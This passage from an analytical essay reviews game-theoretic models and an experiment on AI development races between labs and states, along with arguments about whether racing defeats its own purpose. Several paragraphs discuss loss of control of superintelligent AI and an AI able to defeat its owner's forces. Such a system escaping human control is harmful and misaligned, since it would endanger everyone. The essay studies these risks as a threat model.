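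Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a head start on the odds and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The first part is 0.75% instead of 0.25% because a lab that waits protects its rivals' businesses as well as its own, but considers only its own. The remaining 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize, because a lab loses some of its chance of winning if it waits alone, but not if all the labs wait together.

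If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed no longer helped, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But the share of the gap attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If each lab first had to count all the hazard it added, while still competing for the prize, the probability would fall to 33%, leaving 39% of the gap for the contest to explain. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. The prize and the uncounted harm strengthen each other's effects, because a lab that counts only a third of the harm in effect gives triple weight to whatever it gains from speed.

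Publishing research would remove both motives in this model. If every lab released its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry and raise the danger along with it. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late, keep some findings private and have foreign rivals who would read what they do publish. The result does not contradict what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because in their model teams learn who is ahead but the leader keeps its lead.

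### More labs, and restraint by only one

With four or five labs, research rises to 95% of computing power, the most a lab can spend after setting aside 5% for safety. In these comparisons, Gan isolates the effect on incentives by keeping the industry's total hazard at any given research share the same regardless of the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds its own full hazard, the labs may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn similarly found in a 2026 model, according to Gan, that dividing an industry among more labs shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

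A single lab can reduce the danger by holding back, but not by much. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two, still free to choose, reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the lab cuts its research to 10%, the probability is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do the same.

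A fall of 18 percentage points would be well worth having if it were real, but the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals and have almost no chance of winning the prize. Its rivals also might not slow down. For small changes, they slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business and speed up if it is small, and Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two. A voluntary promise by all three labs would also be unstable, since each could gain by breaking it. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six companies signed in September 2026, because it lets each lab choose its own speed.

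When safety research improves, labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the probability to 53.6% in a race and to 4.1% under a common rule.

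### Scenario assumptions and failed calibrations

The 18 months, the 75%, the number of companies and the assumption that a strict regulatory regime would cut the risk to 40% all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and none of these percentages is a forecast. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the competition must be if labs race, given everything else in the scenario, but not whether they race.

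The conclusions change with the level of risk. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a shared rule lowers it to 3.8%. That is still a large improvement, but the contest now accounts for, on average, only 44% of the reduction. Most of it comes from correcting for the harm that each lab fails to count.

The calibration fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of competition then makes labs settle on a 50% research share. Each month is so dangerous that hurrying greatly reduces exposure to the danger. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either to slow down almost completely or to race as fast as it could. If Gan leaves κ at its original value, all the labs race at the 95% limit.

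The calibration also fails if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having systems in use, or if the regulatory regime would leave a risk above about 49%. It fails too if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because labs would then have so little danger to deter them that they would go beyond the 50% share even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not directly comparable, since the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens and its figure should therefore be higher. Still, if the danger is that small, the model does not show that competition for a prize is what makes labs hurry.

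### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

It seems natural to expect that competitors will hold back if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. In this model, two players are about to be able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

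leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

where π is now the probability that the AGI is aligned, *V* is its value, *S* is the follower's share of that value, *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each player and *I* is the cost of deployment.

A player deploys if leading is better than following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines and cancels out, so each player deploys once

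V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose that an AGI costs 1 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being aligned. If it is aligned, the leader gets 10 and the follower gets nothing. If it is not, it causes a catastrophe worth −100 to each player. Leading is then worth −46 on average and following −50, so each player hurries to deploy, even though both would get zero if neither did. If the catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead, leading is worth −496 and following −500, so the advantage of going first is still 4.

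A player without a rival would compare deployment with doing nothing and would wait until the AGI was worth at least 102. With a rival, it would deploy if the AGI was worth more than 2. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the harm from a catastrophe increases. Someone deciding for both players would set the threshold at 202, because a catastrophe would hurt both.

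The result depends on the assumption that a follower faces the same risk of catastrophe as a leader, meaning that waiting neither stops a rival from deploying nor delays it long enough to make the deployment safer. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can usually expect the peace to continue, so the harm a war would cause remains a reason to refrain.

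The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose there is some chance that the rival will also hold back, and that nothing happens if both do. If the harm from a catastrophe is 100, waiting is the better choice when that chance exceeds 8%. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.8%. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter the players, unless each is almost certain that the other will deploy. Tan intends the model for the end of a race that is already under way, whereas a RAND model covers two states that can still choose whether to start one. Tan's model explains why players who no longer expect each other to hold back keep racing, but not why they stopped expecting it.

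A player that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has more reason to deploy first. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40%. The harm from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out, but counts in favour of deploying. In the example, it adds 10 to the advantage of going first, and it would add 100 if the harm were 1,000. The players most afraid of a catastrophe would then be the quickest to deploy, even if each was wrong to think its own AGI safer.

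Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The players could agree to share the prize, but in the example the leader would wait as long as it should only if the follower got 49.5% of it. Or a regulator could make a developer deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if the system lacked an independent safety certificate. To correct the incentives fully, the deposit would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each player, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global disaster. A smaller deposit would still help somewhat.

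### When high risk stops the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting competitors respond to each other. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, developers decide only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms can see how capable the other has become and can at any time choose a speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full-speed race). A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

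A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, which means that both advance along the threshold at speed *g*. In the simplest version, the hazard λ is the same everywhere above the threshold, and the outcome depends on where it falls:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
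- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets when both race. If the hazard is below it, the firms are jointly better off racing. People outside the firms might strongly disagree, since Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that one firm gets from its own speed. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off if neither raced, but they may race anyway. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so this trap exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Enmity and the contest for a prize have the same role in the earlier models.

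In this middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm that is slightly ahead and right at the safety threshold. If its rival will pace itself after catching up, the leader can slow down and both will stay safe. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. Public commitments could therefore matter. When Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier in September 2026, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In the model, these statements would help only if they changed what each firm believed the others would do.

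Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The danger depends only on the most capable system in the world, so nobody is at risk while the leader stays at the threshold and its rival is still catching up. In Tan's model, waiting removes no risk, and in Gan's, one lab's restraint removes mainly the risk from its own systems. The models differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race largely because they make different assumptions about how much safety a developer can gain by waiting. A front-runner with a long lead can make everyone safer for a time, but a developer that is level with its rivals needs their cooperation to do so.

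Even when the risk is high, the leader races forever if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because it would lose too much growth by pausing and existing systems would remain dangerous until safety research caught up. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain before capability gets that far ahead. Faster safety research also favours staying at the threshold, because firms then give up less growth by doing so. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs use some of the additional safety to go faster.

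Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals adds danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint possible. Teams that choose only once can respond to news of a close race only by taking more risk, whereas firms that keep choosing can also use the information to check that a rival is holding back. If firms can hide their newest systems for a fixed period before release, pacing in the middle range lasts only if that period is short enough, since a longer one lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival notices.

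The version with hidden systems assumes that they create no profit or risk until release, so it leaves out the harm an AI could cause inside the company that built it. If there is any delay at all, it also remains possible at every level of risk that both firms race, although under a weaker definition of equilibrium.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when speed is risky. They ran the experiment online with participants from Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers. Of the 471 people who joined, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

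Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and the players split this prize if they tied.

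A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Players who tied for first place faced the same risk, while losers faced none.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. In the 60% version, if one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win outright and earn about 103 units on average. But if both always chose Unsafe, they could expect only 27 units each, or 7 in the 90% version. The 60% and 90% versions were therefore traps, because each player could gain by taking a little more risk than the other, but both would lose heavily if neither stopped. The 10% version was not a trap, because two players who always chose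 Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, slightly more than if they always chose Safe.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also expected a separate test of each person's appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

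The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In the simpler of the statistical models that included this effect, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled when the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This kind of retaliation could sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it can also keep two players racing after one of them takes a risk.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each participant's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). But in the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández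 Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They also caution that it can't establish whether one player's choice caused the other's.

This experiment supports only weak conclusions about companies or states. The participants were anonymous individuals playing for a few pounds in a short game. They couldn't negotiate or make binding promises, and they had no boards, regulators or voters to answer to. Real developers have much more to lose and more to gain, so they might be more or less cautious than the participants were.

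The experiment also left out the main feature of premise 2, imposing risk on others, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Every participant had a rival, so the study can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. To test the premise directly, researchers would need to make one player's failure harm both players, and compare the results with those of people who played alone.

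## Whether a national race defeats its own purpose

A government that races to AGI accepts extra danger in the hope of becoming safer from its rivals. According to premise 3, the government gains less safety than it expects, because racing makes rivals behave worse and winning may not bring dominance. The main test case is the United States, where advocates of a race usually name China as the rival.

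### The case for racing

The 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for winning in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe as reportedly influential in US policy circles. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

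Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind this view:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI when its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Another state is already racing, or probably will.

The advantage would come from the labour of AGI systems. They could do most of the work people do now, and large groups of them could speed up research, so the state that controlled them would soon have a stronger economy and better weapons. Its lead could grow very quickly if AI systems also designed their own successors, a process known as an intelligence explosion. An authoritarian state with that much power could abolish free elections and spread human-rights abuses.

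On these assumptions, a race can be rational even for a government that takes the dangers seriously. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race but gives an example in which racing makes sense. In the example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers both outcomes equally bad will race, because 10% is the lower risk.

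In this example, the only danger from racing is loss of control. If racing could also cause an equally bad war, a chance of war above about 11% would make holding back the better choice. The example also treats the 20% as fixed, although China's decision might depend on what the United States does.

### What the payoff tables show

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the argument into a game between two states that each either race or hold back. They start with the payoffs as an advocate of racing might see them, then revise them three times. These are the payoffs for one of the two states (they are the same for the other):

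| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Greater dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubtful dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The original case for racing is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

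Adding the dangers of a race, such as misaligned AI and nuclear war, lowers each state's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. Racing is still the better choice for each state.

Doubts about whether the winner could dominate then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance, which requires racing to be better in every case. Racing is still weakly dominant. If the rival holds back, both choices give 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. So a state should still race if it sees any chance that its rival will.

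But those doubts should also have raised the value of holding back alone above 0, because if the winner is less likely to dominate, the loser is less likely to be dominated. If that value were more than 1, holding back would be the weakly dominant choice. It might not be that high, because the state that holds back still faces the dangers its rival creates. Even so, doubts about dominance strengthen the case against racing more than the revised table shows.

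With the numbers as they are, the case for holding back depends on influence over the rival. Suppose the rival holds back with probability *a* if this state holds back, and with probability *b* if it races. In the version with doubtful dominance, holding back is better if

3a > 1 + 2b

If *b* is 50%, *a* has to be above 67%, so raising the rival's probability of restraint from 50% to 60% would not be enough, but raising it to 80% would. Strong influence over the rival could justify holding back even in the original prisoner's dilemma, where the condition is 3*a* > 2 + 2*b*. If *b* is 20% in that game, *a* has to be above 80%.

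Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect such influence. A state that races may convince its rival that the rival must race too, or that mutual restraint is impossible. A state that holds back can also use other means to stop its rival, such as agreements or deterrence. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't apply to a game where the two states choose once, simultaneously. They apply only if the rival sees what the first state is doing and has time to respond, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

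In the last revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would make AI safer. The game is now a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Even a state with no influence should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival doing so above one third.

That threshold depends on the exact payoffs, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on anything except the order of the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the threshold would be two thirds. The payoff of 5 also comes from the benefits of cooperation, which require the states to do more than hold back. It therefore depends on premise 6, particularly on whether rivals could reach and verify an agreement.

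### The dangers that come with the prize

Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, but they start from the main assumptions behind the race. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

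To be decisive, the advantage would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A well-informed Chinese government would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might steal the research and keep up, leaving the United States with no lasting lead. If American security prevented theft, China might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about such a race in which players who fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

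They consider three ways a racing state might avoid war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but it would struggle to conceal the construction, energy use and supply chains of such a large project. Or China might hold off attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

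Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. It is also hard to imagine a state starting a war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. A race could also raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

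War could also start by mistake. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state afraid of losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike might let machines decide when to launch them. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a war believing it would probably win.

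Even if the United States avoided war, it could lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead would be decisive only if AI improved so fast that rivals could neither keep up nor intervene. Researchers would then have very little time to check whether their safety methods still worked on the new systems. Losing control would also be especially harmful, because a system that could defeat every foreign army would be strong enough to defeat its owner's.

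If the system did stay under control, the few people in charge of it could have as much power over their own country as over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely, whether those people worked for a company or for the national security establishment. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. This is a strong objection for citizens, but some leaders might find it less persuasive, since they could expect to be among the people in charge.

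In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. They conclude that cooperation is possible even if inspections are far from perfect.

The argument is strongest against people who are confident that superintelligence would bring dominance. Someone who expects a useful but limited advantage has less reason to fear a preventive attack or a sudden loss of control. But they also have much less reason to race, because the loser could recover.

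### Whether a lead would bring dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but a lead of one level might not be enough. The advantage a state gets from a lead in time therefore depends on how fast AI is improving. A rival six months behind is half a level behind if AI advances one level a year, but five levels behind if it advances ten. To lead by 15 levels, a state would need to be 15 years ahead at the slower pace but only 18 months ahead at the faster one.

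Outsiders can't easily measure the gap between the leading models and those behind them, because developers keep much of their data, code and computing private. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers with opposing views, Miles Brundage expects other states to be close behind even if the United States stays ahead.

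One reason is that catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier. Rivals can train their own systems on a leading model's answers or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies in 2025 at level 2 or 3 and doubt that quick fixes over a few months could bring them to level 4 or 5.

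A rival that stole a model would not necessarily catch up, because it would still need experts who could improve the model and enough computing power to run it. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that steal American systems, so restrictions on chip exports could preserve part of the lead. Better security would also help, but Katzke and Futerman warn that strict surveillance could put off talented researchers, and that concentrating a project in fewer places would make it easier to attack.

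Turning better AI into military power also takes time. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that rapid military dominance through AI was rather unlikely. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. A state with better AI would still have to manufacture them, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

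Nuclear weapons may be an even greater obstacle. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker couldn't test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep critical systems off networks. A few surviving weapons would be enough to make an invasion disastrous. Fearon therefore doubts that a state could safely invade another nuclear power, even with a huge economic and conventional military advantage.

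An intelligence explosion could overcome some of these obstacles by widening the gap before rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that dominance requires people to stay in control of the leading system, and that rapid improvement makes staying in control less likely. They still think dominance is possible. AI could improve both computer security and attacks on it, and nobody knows which would benefit more.

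The danger of war depends on what rivals believe, and they may believe that dominance is possible even if it isn't. In the same collection, Karl Mueller notes that leaders who feared a disarming strike might attack first even if their rival was technically unable to carry one out. A state that races could therefore provoke an attack over an advantage it would never have gained.

### When two states are in a prisoner's dilemma

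Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, work out when a state gains by accelerating. In their model, two states each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. Four variables determine the payoffs:

- *A* is the value of being first.
- *B* is the value of being second.
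- *x* is the chance that a state at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates, and it is always below one half.
- *c* is the cost to each state of the added danger if either of them accelerates.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A state that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if

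(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then stable and better for both, but mutual acceleration is stable too.

Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a state at the baseline pace has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then brings a gain of 20 before the cost of the danger. The payoffs for one state are:

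| Cost of the danger | Both at baseline | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

If the loss is 10, each state accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. If the loss is 30, a state should stay at the baseline pace as long as it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the loss is 100, a 20% chance that the rival will stay at that pace is enough.

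The value of second place matters as much as the value of first. If being second meant subjugation, worth −100 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone would be 50, and a loss of 30 would no longer deter either state. Doubts about whether the winner would dominate reduce the gain from accelerating, because they bring the values of first and second place closer together.

Abraham and colleagues also consider states that choose in each round, until AGI arrives, whether to accelerate. The states might agree that if either accelerates once, both will accelerate from then on. Take the example with a cost of 10, and assume that the benefits from AI before AGI do not depend on the pace. A state that accelerates alone then gains only if AGI arrives in that round, because its rival will accelerate in the next. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, lasting restraint is worth 60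 and breaking the agreement is worth 52. Breaking it is the better choice only if the chance is above 50%.

A round is in effect the time it takes a rival to notice the acceleration and respond. Better monitoring shortens the round, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because a short head start is more likely to decide who builds it first.

Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until states can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the dangers. In all their games, a state wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Without verification, neither state can be sure the other is holding back. And if both think the advantage of being first outweighs the danger, each still wants to accelerate in the single-round game, even if they agree on the facts.

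The report assumes that both states see the risks the same way. If one state rates the danger as a loss of 10 and the other rates it as a loss of 30, the first will accelerate. The second, though more worried, will then accelerate too, because it prefers a payoff of 30 to a payoff of 10.

### Whether a long wait would be more dangerous

Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection she wrote with colleagues, that moving quickly could make war less likely. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states don't know what their rivals can do. A state that can't tell whether a rival's new system is for defence or attack will assume the worst. It may then expand its own programme, or strike early because it expects to be weaker later.

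Kreps suggests that AGI could reduce this uncertainty by helping leaders predict how others will respond. It might simulate the economic effects of sanctions, for example, or estimate whether a blockade would lead to a wider war. If rivals used similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. A quick and fairly open transition could therefore be safer than decades in which states secretly developed near-AGI systems.

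This argument depends on Kreps's stated assumptions that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can observe rivals' progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of computing they use. If AGI is much closer, less of the ambiguous period remains to be cut short. Brundage, who argues the opposite case in the same collection, predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

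A race is also likely to reduce the openness her argument depends on, because states hide research that rivals could copy. Kreps acknowledges that sharing information could put a state at a disadvantage if its rival does not share too. Several of her remedies, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware, would also work if development were slow. The uncertainty she describes is therefore a good reason for more transparency but a much weaker reason for speed. If a race halved the length of the ambiguous period but doubled the yearly risk of war, the total risk would stay about the same.

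Her historical example also suggests that uncertainty can continue after a powerful technology arrives. She cites the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The atomic bomb existed throughout those years, and both sides had it for most of them. AGI might be different because it could help leaders understand each other, but it could also give them new reasons for fear.

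### Whether China is racing

The case for an American race is much weaker if China is not trying to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in such a race. Their evidence was that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. They also cited a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment and resources supported the view that China was racing to AGI.

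Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be focusing on building frontier models, and China on spreading AI through its economy. That would still be serious competition, but not a race to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

This evidence is mostly about what China says and does in public. A government that planned to race might hide its intentions, and wide adoption of AI could give it skills and computing power for a later race. But Katzke and Futerman argue that other states could observe the construction of the huge data centres that superintelligence would probably require. Detection would become harder if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed or let developers spread training across many sites.

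The evidence therefore suggests China was not committed to a race, but it doesn't show what China would do if the United States committed to one. An American race could cause the Chinese race it was meant to pre-empt. A country that is ahead also has time to wait for better evidence about its rival's intentions, though waiting is riskier the smaller its lead is. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading.

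If China were certain to race whatever the United States did, all four of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables would favour an American race. The two decline to say whether the tables' numbers would be right in that case, partly because human extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance. They also think no state is ever certain to race.

The answer depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the RAND model it adds none, because one accelerating state is enough to cause all the harm, but Abraham and colleagues note that this assumption may be wrong. In the numerical example above, suppose that one accelerating state causes a harm of 30 and two cause a harm of 60. If China accelerates, staying at the baseline pace is worth 10 to the United States and joining in is worth 0, so the United States should hold back even if it is certain that China will accelerate. If two accelerating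 states cause a harm of only 40, joining in is worth 20, and the United States should join. To justify racing against a determined rival, an advocate therefore has to show that the better chance of winning outweighs the danger that a second racer adds.

### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project began because American leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They were right that a bomb was feasible, but the German programme never came close to producing one. They couldn't have known this when the project began, and they couldn't have negotiated inspections with a government they were fighting. A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore be a reasonable basis for action. The United States and China have better opportunities to find out what the other is doing with AI.

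The project also shows how hard it is to keep a lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that Soviet spies obtained key information during the war. Stalin made the Soviet bomb a much higher priority after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. During its four years as the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States could not dominate the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own. This is limited evidence about AI, because superintelligence might give its owner more power than a small stock of atomic bombs did.

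Some of those involved thought that even losing to Germany would be better than taking certain risks. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with a test that might ignite the atmosphere. In terms of the payoff tables, he thought the worst outcome of racing was worse than the worst outcome of losing.

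The race continued after the original reason for it was gone. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany was far from having a bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the first American test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

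## The claim that someone less careful would build it first

Rotblat's colleagues could tell themselves that others would build the bomb without them. AI companies justify staying in the race in a similar way, arguing that if a careful company held back, a less careful one would soon build the same system. Premise 4 of the case against reckless plans is that this is false. Whether the premise is true depends on who the other developers are, how far behind they are and how they react when one company slows down.

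### The companies' argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular company builds it.
2. A careful company at the frontier takes the place of a careless one. It can also set norms for the industry and inform government policy.
3. A careful company therefore lowers the total risk by taking part.

Amodei has made this case for Anthropic in a series of essays. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Semafor, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

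In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown but gave the same reasons as before for building AI at all. He wrote that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way was to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially.

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He claims that a company run this way could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods the company publishes, and they have to match its good practices to hire the best people. Its public risk analyses also help outsiders oversee the industry.

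Amodei says this does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Yet one of his reasons for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument about displacement. A company lowers risk by displacement only if it builds AI before someone worse does. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example even if it is second, although he thinks the leader has more influence.

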